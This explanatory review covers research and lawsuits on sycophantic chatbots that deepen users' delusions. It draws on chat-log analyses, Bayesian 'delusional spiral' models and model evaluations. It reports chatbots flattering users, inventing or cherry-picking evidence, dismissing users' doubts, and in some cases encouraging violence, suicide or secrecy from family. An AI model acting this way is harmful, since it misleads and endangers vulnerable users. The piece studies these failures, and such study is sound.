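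Cheng and colleagues also found that participants often described the endorsing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their own view. In one experiment, endorsement had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the adviser less, but its endorsement affected them just as strongly.

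The blind spot may depend on already having a side. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who were unsure of a theory rated the AI arguing for it and the AI arguing against it as about equally unbiased. Favouritism is also hard to notice in a single conversation. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot will tend to agree both with someone who asks whether films are getting longer and with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. A user who asks only one of these questions has no reason to suspect that the answer depended on the wording.

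People do not always prefer an AI that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled agreeing, neutral and challenging AIs, then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. A majority (54.6%) picked the agreeing AI, mainly because they felt that it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want. When Costello and colleagues combined the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, across all four conspiracy experiments, participants rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher when it argued against their theory.

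A preference for an agreeing AI can matter even if a single conversation barely changes anyone's views, because people choose which chatbot to return to. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day. Those with the agreeing AI felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral AI, but they reported stronger intentions to act on their AI's advice.

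## In the crisis cases, who chose the direction?

In a persuasion experiment, researchers decide in advance which way the chatbot will push, but nobody makes that decision when someone opens ChatGPT to work on a spreadsheet or a screenplay. The evidence from the crisis cases suggests that users and chatbots both influenced the direction. Users often raised the subject, while chatbots made their ideas grander, added new claims and instructions, and sometimes argued users out of their doubts.

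### What 19 users' chat logs contain

The most detailed evidence comes from the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they ran a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some participants. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample can be used to study delusional conversations but not to compare them with ordinary ones. One user supplied almost a third of the 391,562 messages.

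The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used a language model to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it. To check the scores, human raters labelled 560 of the messages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.61 among the raters and 0.57 between the model and the raters' majority. These averages are respectable, but agreement was far lower for some labels.

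The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 80%, but as more than 70% in the caption to a chart of averages per user. Either way, most replies flattered or endorsed the user. That alone can't explain why these conversations went wrong, because ordinary chatbots flatter people too. Using a different definition, Frantzi and colleagues classified as sycophantic 98% of their conversations with a chatbot that had no set stance.

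Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones, and the team measured how the chatbot responded within the next three messages.

When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. These categories overlap because a chatbot can do several of these things at once.

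When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the feelings behind them in 59.6% of cases. It discouraged violence in only 16.7% and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, possibly a mix-up with the figure for discouragement.) One user, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

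These percentages rest on very few people. Only three users sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones. The labels on the chatbots' replies were also checked less thoroughly than those on the users' messages. Of ten replies the model labelled as encouraging violence, most human raters agreed with the label on only three, and the result was the same for encouraging self-harm. The labels may be more accurate directly after a user has mentioned violence, when the meaning is clearer, but the one-third figure is still a rough estimate.

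### What the order of messages can show

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. In the first result, the chatbot seems to be following the user, but it may have encouraged the user's interest earlier. One user had a chatbot play a character from a screenplay, and developed romantic feelings for it after it produced love letters. A count that starts when the user declares love would leave out those letters.

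To find out who started a theme, researchers would need to see where it first appeared in the user's whole history, but five of the 19 logs contain only one conversation. ChatGPT also stores alternative versions when a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, and Moore and colleagues followed only one version of each conversation. Their analysis would therefore miss a user who steered the chatbot by asking for new replies until one was pleasing. The researchers also omitted hidden messages, which users don't see but which can affect the chatbot's replies. The logs don't show what users had read or watched before opening the app.

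Mehta and colleagues found that their model predicted users' delusional messages better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages as well as the users' own. This is consistent with the chatbot influencing users, but doesn't prove it. A person whose mania is getting worse might hint at a delusion, which the chatbot then puts into words before the person states it openly. The person might have said the same thing without the chatbot.

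The chatbots also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users. This suggests the chatbots did more than repeat what users told them, although a long reply gives a chatbot more chances to endorse a delusion.

Users' accounts suggest that few went looking for what they ended up believing. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or joint work on grand theories, and some described romantic attachments they had not sought. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the most common reasons for using a chatbot were companionship, creativity or leisure, and emotional support. However, people's reasons for starting don't show whether they or the chatbot changed the subject,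 and people who regret an episode may remember the chatbot as leading it.

Grandiose delusions, such as having a special mission, were 1.7 times as common in these reports as persecutory ones, although persecutory delusions are usually the most common in psychotic illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, since a chatbot that praises its users will encourage grand ideas about themselves more than fears of being followed. People with grandiose delusions may also enjoy talking to chatbots more.

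### From affirming an idea to defending it

Logs, news reports and lawsuits describe chatbots treating a user's idea in four ways: affirming it, enlarging it, adding new claims or actions, and arguing against the user's doubts or wish for help. One case can include all four. The labels used by Moore and colleagues give a rough sense of how common each was:

| What the chatbot did | Closest label | Share of chatbot messages, averaged across users | Model's labels that most human raters confirmed |
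|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the idea | Praise or endorsement | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Enlarged it | Giving the user or the idea grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Added something new | Claiming or implying that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Argued against doubts | Dismissing counter-evidence | 2.7% | None in the sample |

These figures are only a loose guide to who chose the direction. A chatbot's claim to be sentient introduces a new idea only if the user hadn't already suggested it. The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, because human raters often disagreed with the model. The raters agreed with each other about dismissing counter-evidence no more often than they would by chance. Arguing against doubts may also look rare because it can happen only when a doubt comes up.

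Much of the detail about individual cases comes from lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. Plaintiffs have reason to present the chatbot as the instigator, while the company has reason to present the user as the instigator, and both can quote selectively from a long transcript.

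The claim that chatbots only affirm users' beliefs fits some cases well. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who, by his own account, already had intense delusions when he shared them with ChatGPT. He alleges that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Encouraging a suicide attempt, if it happened, goes beyond affirming his beliefs.

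Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, brought much less to his conversations with ChatGPT. In 2025, he came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that it began with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the insight. Over the next three weeks, he and the chatbot developed it into a theory that could supposedly break the encryption protecting online communications. Brooks chose the subject and supplied the hunch, but ChatGPT built up his amateur remark into a supposedly world-changing discovery.

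In other cases, the chatbot seems to have supplied an idea the user lacked. One user in the sample studied by Moore and colleagues started from the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, without saying what they should be, and the chatbot invented a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

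Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. According to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), which carried Hill's report for The New York Times, he began discussing simulation theory with it in May 2025. The theory is that we live in a computer-generated copy of the world. ChatGPT applied the theory to him, writing, "It was built to contain you. But it failed. You're waking up" (quoted from the same report in Longreads, 2025). It also advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and cut all social ties, according to the summary of the case in *Lost in Delusion*.

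Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that Hill had shown that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions, but not that it caused them. Whether it caused them is a separate question from who chose their direction. Torres chose to discuss simulation theory, which many people do without harm, but nothing in these accounts suggests that he proposed giving up his medication or his friends.

A more extreme allegation is that the chatbot also chose the subject. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced a lawsuit in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. ChatGPT ordinarily replies to messages, so "unprompted" may mean that he hadn't raised these ideas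 himself. The evidence so far is a press release from one side, but if the full transcript supports the allegation, the case would be a clear exception to the idea that users choose the direction.

### When the chatbot argues against doubt

Hill and Freedman counted more than 50 times that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and it kept reassuring him that the discovery was real. Chandra and colleagues note that both Brooks and Torres came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

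Torres has also said that, less than a week into the episode, a message appeared in the chat telling him to seek mental help. The message gave him a reason to stop, but Tom's Hardware reports that, by his account, it quickly vanished and the chatbot explained it away.

In a similar exchange, a user in the sample studied by Moore and colleagues countered a chatbot's claims about AI sentience with articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to suppress. *Lost in Delusion* lists another case, in which ChatGPT told a man with delusions of persecution, "Erik, you're not crazy". He later killed his mother and himself.

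*Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* (Dupré, 2026) describes a suit over the death of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama. She first used ChatGPT for emails and expenses. Her family alleges that it encouraged her religious delusions and her suicide, and told her she was not delusional but "prophetic". OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment. Telling someone they are not delusional is usually a response to a doubt, either their own or one they heard from a relative.

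A chatbot that answers "yes, it's real" to a user who suspects it isn't is engaging in counter-attitudinal persuasion, because it is arguing against the user's own doubt. Brooks was in a similar position when he asked whether his discovery was real. He resembled the participants in the experiments by Costello and colleagues who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and who moved by more than ten points when standard GPT-4o argued for it. The chatbot does much the same thing as GPT-4o did in those experiments, except that nobody has instructed it to persuade.

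The comparison is limited because the chatbot is also defending something the user believed an hour earlier and may still hope is true. It opposes the user's latest message but agrees with most of the conversation before it, so a researcher would record disagreement from single messages but agreement from the whole log. Both readings would be right, so the crisis cases aren't pure examples of influence through agreement.

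This also makes it harder to say what role sycophancy played. A chatbot that agreed with whatever the user had just said should have agreed with the doubts too. One that defends a theory against its user's doubts may be staying consistent with its own earlier messages, or predicting that someone who asks "am I crazy?" wants to hear "no". We can't tell which from the logs, because both could produce the same reply.

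### The update that OpenAI withdrew

If the same person sends the same message to two versions of a chatbot and gets different replies, the developer's choices helped set the direction of the conversation.

A lawsuit over the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man, describes a change in how ChatGPT responded to him. *'Tell Everyone'* (Cole, 2026) reports that in February 2024 he told ChatGPT he loved it, to see how it would respond, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered the same declaration with "I love you too." Gordon's side of the exchange had hardly changed, but the model was not the only difference, since he had spent another year talking to ChatGPT and it could draw on stored information about him. His mother sued OpenAI in January 2026, alleging that excessive sycophancy, humanlike features and memory had made the product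 dangerous.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. It later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Many of the harms in the reports collected by Morrin and colleagues began between April and September 2025. But ChatGPT also gained the ability to refer to all of a user's past conversations in April. One user, who had worked on screenplays with ChatGPT almost daily for a year and a half, told CBS News that she and many others began to spiral when its memory changed. More people were using chatbots too, which could produce more reports without any change in the product.

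The withdrawn update can't account for most of the cases described here. Torres's discussions of simulation theory and Brooks's episode both began in May, after OpenAI had removed the update. The earlier version of GPT-4o remained available and may have been sycophantic enough to account for them. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with the later GPT-5, although they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

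In response to Hill's report on Torres, OpenAI said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing negative behaviour. The word "existing" implies that the problem began with the user, which fits the man who already had delusions when he came to ChatGPT better than it fits Brooks, who came with a question about pi. In August 2025, OpenAI described plans to make the chatbot more empathetic and direct users in crisis to outside help.

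### What "user-chosen" means when someone is ambivalent

Many suicidal people don't have one direction in mind, although the question of who chose the direction assumes that they do. Edwin Shneidman, a founder of the scientific study of suicide, described ambivalence as the usual inner attitude of a suicidal person, who may want to die and also want someone to intervene. In the 1970s, the psychologist Maria Kovacs and the psychiatrist Aaron Beck measured the wish to live and the wish to die separately, because a person can have both.

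Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. In a lawsuit, his parents allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. They allege that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it and to let their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

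OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, and had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot could recommend a crisis line many times and still, in one reply, discourage someone from telling their family. The accounts differ over which part of Raine's thinking counts as his own choice. In its answer, the company emphasises that his suicidal thoughts began before he used the chatbot. But if the complaint is right, the wish for someone to stop him was also his own, and the chatbot argued against it.

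For an ambivalent person, almost any reply supports one thing they want and opposes another. Encouraging a plan for suicide is pro-attitudinal persuasion for the wish to die and counter-attitudinal persuasion for the wish to live. Suggesting a call to a friend is the reverse. The chatbot helps set the direction by choosing which wish to support, even if it never introduces an idea of its own.

Gordon's chats are a less dangerous example. After he broke up with his partner, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to get back together with her but that this was probably a bad idea. ChatGPT agreed that it was a bad idea for now, told him he wasn't a bad person for wishing otherwise, and invited him to keep coming back to the chat. Because he had expressed both a wish and a doubt, ChatGPT would also have been agreeing with him if it had encouraged him to call her.

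Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing use the same freedom deliberately, so that clients hear more of one side of their ambivalence. A chatbot that dwells on a user's hopelessness could accidentally have the opposite effect. Acknowledging despair isn't wrong in itself, though. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, and that understanding the feelings behind them is part of good care. But a single reply can blur the difference between telling someone that their pain makes sense and telling them that their plan does.

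"User-chosen" could mean that the user mentioned something first, that they kept returning to it, or that they would still want it on a calmer day. Brooks raised the mathematics and kept returning to it, but he also asked about 50 times whether it was real. Counting only the first mention makes him responsible for the whole theory and ignores those questions.

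## How can repeated agreement lead to a firm false belief?

One agreeable conversation shifts an established opinion by a few points at most, but some people in the crisis cases became certain of ideas they had not held a month earlier. Small shifts could add up if each reply follows the direction of the user's last message. A user who has become slightly surer says something slightly bolder, the chatbot supports that too, and the cycle repeats. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop, in which even a user who reasons perfectly can become certain of a falsehood.

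### A conversation, round by round

The user in the model is unsure about a single claim. Chandra and colleagues use the example of whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, with a probability that matches her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence. One might be a study that either finds a link between vaccines and autism or finds none. The other might be a report of a child who had either a severe reaction to a flu shot or just a sore arm.
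3. The chatbot picks one piece to report. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the result.
4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Each piece of evidence is weak, with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. A user who trusts the chatbot therefore assumes that a report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, and she multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5.

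Suppose she starts out 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, or odds of 1 to 1, and mentions doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot reports a severe reaction, and her odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A second supporting report takes her to 69%, a third to 77% and a sixth to 92%. After twelve in a row, her odds are about 130 to 1, just above 99%. Chandra and colleagues chose 99% as the point at which someone might act on a false belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. They call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user reaches 99% within 100 rounds.

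None of the twelve reports moved her by more than ten points, and the last moved her by less than half a point. An experiment that measured any single round would find a modest effect.

An opposing report cancels a supporting one, so she needs twelve more supporting reports than opposing ones. The loop makes such a lead likely. When she is 50% confident in the false belief, she is as likely to voice it as the truth, and a sycophantic chatbot will support either. Once her confidence reaches 77%, she voices the false belief about three-quarters of the time, and every supporting reply makes her more likely to voice it again.

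Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false belief. Even a chatbot that flattered in one reply out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. The researchers cite an estimate that real models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time, but that figure comes from tests very different from these conversations.

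In another set of simulations, the chatbot made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every level. Invented evidence therefore causes some of the harm by itself, and following the user's opinion adds to it.

### A chatbot that never lies

Making the chatbot truthful helps only partly, because it can still select which true evidence to report. If each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false belief, a chatbot with two pieces to choose from can report a supporting one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). An impartial chatbot that picks at random does so 40% of the time.

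The table shows a trusting user who starts at 50%. The 50% rate in the last column was simulated, and the other two rates were calculated from the model's settings.

| Chatbot | Chance of a report supporting the false belief when the user voices it | Chance when the user voices the truth | Users who reach 99% confidence in the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | Under 1% |
| Always flatters but reports only true evidence | 64% | 16% | About 15% |
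| Always flatters and may invent evidence | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The truthful flatterer cherry-picks evidence but doesn't lie. Because most of the evidence favours the truth, its next report is more likely to do so too, unless the user is more than about 71% confident in the false belief. Above that level, the cherry-picking outweighs the evidence, and the next report is more likely to support the false belief. Most undecided users therefore drift towards the truth, but a user who starts out 77% sure of the false belief will more likely than not become certain of it.

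### Users who suspect flattery

The users so far reason perfectly but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that it may be sycophantic but not how often. These informed users estimate its sycophancy as they go and discount its reports to match. If they decide that it flatters most of the time, they learn little from it and their confidence stays near 50%.

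Spirals were much rarer among informed users than among trusting users. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the chart for informed users runs only up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for trusting users. Informed users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. When more than about 60% of replies were sycophantic, the rate of spirals fell again because the flattery was easy to spot. Flattery that relied on true evidence was harder to detect and misled informed users more often than flattery that relied on invented evidence.

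Chandra and colleagues stress that warnings don't eliminate the problem, and that even a small increase would matter with hundreds of millions of users. But the size of the drop is at least as important. Most of the danger in the model comes from misplaced trust. Someone who reasons perfectly from an accurate picture of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood only about once in a hundred conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible.

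Warnings would probably help real people less than they help the model's informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports and keeps a perfect tally over 100 rounds, which nobody does. Brooks and Torres both came to suspect flattery but kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and accepted it as valid or even welcomed it.

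### A fixed goal and a borrowed one

Unlike a chatbot in a persuasion experiment, the sycophant in the model only supports the user's latest statement, so it would help her towards the truth if she voiced that instead. She can become certain that vaccines are dangerous without anyone intending to convince her.

The direction in which the user's belief moves therefore depends on where she first leans. Under the model's settings, an undecided user who first states the false belief would become certain of it about three times in four if the chatbot always flatters and may invent evidence. She can still avoid this by voicing the other view often enough early on, because the chatbot will support that too.

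In the same model, a persuader with a fixed goal would lead far more users to a firm false belief than a truthful sycophant, which has no such goal. Suppose a chatbot always argues that vaccines are dangerous, whatever the user says, but reports only true evidence. In each round, it has a 64% chance of having a report that supports its claim. Nearly all trusting users would reach 99% confidence within 100 rounds, compared with about 15% of those talking to the truthful sycophant. If the persuader could invent evidence, every trusting user would reach 99% confidence in twelve rounds.

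When people trust both equally, the model's persuader is far more effective than its sycophant because it never supports the truth in any round, so the model doesn't show that agreement is stronger than persuasion. Any advantage for the sycophant would have to come from something outside the model, either greater trust or longer conversations. The evidence on trust is mixed. Participants often saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased, but telling conspiracy believers that an AI was meant to change their minds made no detectable difference to its effect.

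### Examples that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their chatbot takes the user's guess as given and produces the kind of examples that would then be expected, rather than searching for the most flattering evidence. The user mistakes the examples for independent ones from the world, and so counts her own guess as evidence for itself.

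They prove that the average belief across users does not change in this situation. Suppose 100 users are each 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, as in the vaccine example. On average, 60 voice that view and 40 voice the opposite. The chatbot's examples match the stated view 60% of the time, so 52 users hear that vaccines are dangerous and their belief rises to 69%, while 48 hear that vaccines are safe and their belief falls to 50%. The average is still 60%.

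Over many rounds, however, the users' beliefs drift apart, until about 60 are almost certain that vaccines are dangerous and 40 are almost certain of the opposite. Hardly anyone is still in doubt, although the group as a whole has learned nothing. An impartial source would have led nearly all of them to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on people with their version of Wason's number task. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, and everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, and then received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. In Wason's version people chose their own tests, whereas here the AI chose the examples. The researchers varied its instructions:

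| How the AI chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

If someone guessed "increases by two", an example chosen to fit the guess might be 8, 10, 12, and one chosen to contradict it might be 2, 8, 14. Both follow the true rule, so the AI could mislead people without telling them anything false.

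The ordinary chatbot resembled the confirming one, which suggests that chatbots tend to give confirming examples by default. But the ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence by only about five points. The large gap between it and the random examples arose mostly because random examples sharply lowered people's confidence in wrong guesses. The main harm was that people missed a correction they would otherwise have received.

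Contradicting people's guesses helped them less than ignoring the guesses, perhaps because the example 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "increases by equal steps", which is also wrong. In a fifth group, 11.8% of people found the rule after talking to a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples. People who used the ordinary chatbot did no better, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the praise.

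Participants who saw random examples were the most likely to leave before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% for confirming examples). This could have distorted the results somewhat, but hardly enough to produce a fivefold difference in discovery. A more important limit is that the task took about five minutes and nobody cared about the answer. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political or social beliefs might be harder to shift, or that chatbots might be even more agreeable about them.

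### If evidence also comes from elsewhere

The user in the vaccine model learns only from the chatbot. If she also read the news, each outside report would have a 60% chance of supporting the truth, so five reports would on average cancel one chatbot reply supporting her false belief. A user who is already nearly certain would need about five outside reports per round to offset a chatbot that invents evidence, but only three for every two rounds to offset one that just cherry-picks it. A person who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day easily sees that many reports, but someone who talks to it all night may not.

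Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as a ball rolling in a landscape. Its position is the log of the odds, so zero means complete doubt. Without flattery the landscape has one valley, and if the user has no bias either way, the valley lies at zero and the ball rolls back there. Flattery pushes the ball further in whichever direction it has already gone. The strength of this push is:

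push = how strongly the chatbot echoes the user × how much the user enjoys the flattery

Once the push exceeds a threshold, the model has two stable states, certainty of the truth and certainty of the falsehood. The push depends on the chatbot's sycophancy multiplied by the user's responsiveness to flattery, so a user who is indifferent to flattery is safe even with a very sycophantic chatbot. In the model, good evidence from the sources a chatbot retrieves can move a user out of the false belief, but only if it is strong enough to overcome the barrier between the two states. This remedy largely fails if the chatbot selects its sources to please the user. The model may explain why someone might seem unmoved by objections and then suddenly recover, but nobody has measured these quantities in real people, so it can't predict how much evidence recovery would take.

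The assumption that the user gets no outside evidence is more realistic for people with delusions. They may read the same news as everyone else but give it no weight, or take it as part of a plot. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) also lists a blurred sense of which thoughts are one's own among the core symptoms of psychosis. That could make it harder to notice that a chatbot is repeating one's own idea, which the user in both models also fails to notice.

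Illness can also change how sure a user is before the conversation starts. A user who arrives 90% sure needs only six supporting replies to pass 99%, half as many as an undecided user needs. The chatbot would then have contributed less to the final belief, although the person might look just as deluded.

### If friends object

In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti added other people to their model. They simulated a network of 1,000 people who talk to a chatbot and are also influenced by the views of people they know. Without intervention, the group stayed deluded. When a few well-connected members learned the truth and held to it, the rest gave up the false belief too.

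The rescue follows partly from the model's assumptions. These "teachers" ignore everyone else's opinion and become steadily more certain without limit, so their influence must eventually win. Real friends can lose patience or be persuaded themselves. The model is useful for what it implies about isolation, which is that other people's influence on someone grows with the number of connections that person has, and someone with no connections receives none.

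Isolation is common in the crisis cases, and the three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested whether an agreeing AI might cause it. Participants who used the agreeing AI spent as much time with other people as those who used the neutral AI, but they rated their satisfaction with social interactions slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. In a separate experiment, people who had discussed a personal problem with the agreeing AI felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. A user could therefore see friends as often as before without mentioning a belief that those friends might have questioned.

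Friends don't always object either. Chandra and colleagues compare their model to co-rumination, in which adolescent friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

### If flattery wears off

A trusting user in the model gives the hundredth supporting report as much weight as the first. This makes sense only if each report contains new evidence. A chatbot can keep supplying new arguments for a long time, but many of its replies in real conversations are praise or elaboration.

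Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best test of whether the effect of agreement builds with repetition. If it compounded as it does in the model, participants should have become more certain over their twelve conversations, but their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

This is evidence against a general build-up of certainty, but it doesn't directly test the loop. Participants chose from 16 topics, including friendships and sleep habits, so they didn't have to return to the same belief, and the AI's memory didn't carry over between conversations. A person in a delusional spiral discusses one idea every day with a chatbot whose memory may carry over.

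Ibrahim and colleagues found that the AI's main effects were no larger among people with weaker social networks. They therefore found no sign that lonely people tire of flattery more slowly because they have fewer alternatives. However, their main outcomes concerned relationships and advice rather than false beliefs, and people in the crisis cases were often far more isolated than someone with a small circle of friends.

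### If the chatbot stops agreeing

The loop also needs a chatbot that keeps supporting the belief, and chatbots vary widely in whether they do. Sterna and colleagues sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages were written as if by a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived user who gradually became psychotic. Claude Opus 4.5 began to describe the situation in clinical terms on day 5 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. Because the script was fixed, the experiment can't show whether an early objection would have changed what a real user wrote next.

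*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 passages from the chat logs of 18 harmed users and asked newer models for the next reply. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour in 86.2% of their replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when asked again, so part of the improvement comes from choosing especially bad passages. Still, GPT-5.4 does not always support what the user believes.

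Models can respond less safely as conversations get longer. Moore and colleagues found that when users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. *Lost in Delusion* reports that smaller open models also intervened much less often when a user's distress was part of a delusion, although they recognised the distress when asked directly.

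Judging by the chat logs, the model also seems partly wrong about the source of the chatbot's support. In the simulations, the user's last statement determines the chatbot's next reply. When Mehta and colleagues estimated what predicted a chatbot's delusional messages, they found that a user's delusional message had a strong effect that faded within a turn or two, while the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had a more lasting effect. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of another, while the user's raised them by about 27%.

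If these associations reflect real influence, the simulated user could not rely on expressing doubt to escape the false belief. A few doubtful messages could get a purely sycophantic chatbot to stop affirming the belief, but not a chatbot that follows its own earlier replies. That chatbot would keep promoting the belief it first took from her, much like one instructed to persuade her, and she would not know that the instructions had in effect come from her own messages.

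## Does the answer depend on how influence is measured?

Chatbots that argue against people's beliefs usually have more influence than chatbots that agree with them if influence means the average number of points people move on a scale. Chatbots that agree may have more influence if it means near-certainty, action or severe harm to a few people, although it is much harder to establish how much of that harm they caused.

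### Points and log-odds

Someone who goes from 90% to 99% sure of a claim has moved only nine points but has lost nine-tenths of their remaining doubt. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, capture this better than points do:

log-odds = ln(probability ÷ (1 − probability))

Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the person started.

| Change in confidence | Points | Odds before and after | Change in log-odds |
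|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 68.6% | +13.6 | 1.2 to 1, then 2.2 to 1 | +0.58 |
| 90% to 99% | +9 | 9 to 1, then 99 to 1 | +2.40 |
| 81% to 68% | −13 | 4.3 to 1, then 2.1 to 1 | −0.70 |
| 98% to 99% | +1 | 49 to 1, then 99 to 1 | +0.70 |

The first row shows the average shift that Costello and colleagues found when GPT-4o without safeguards argued for conspiracy theories people were unsure about. The second row is an invented example of a user whose chatbot confirms what they already believe, since nobody measured confidence before and after the crisis cases. The first change is 1.5 times as large as the second in points, but a quarter as large in log-odds.

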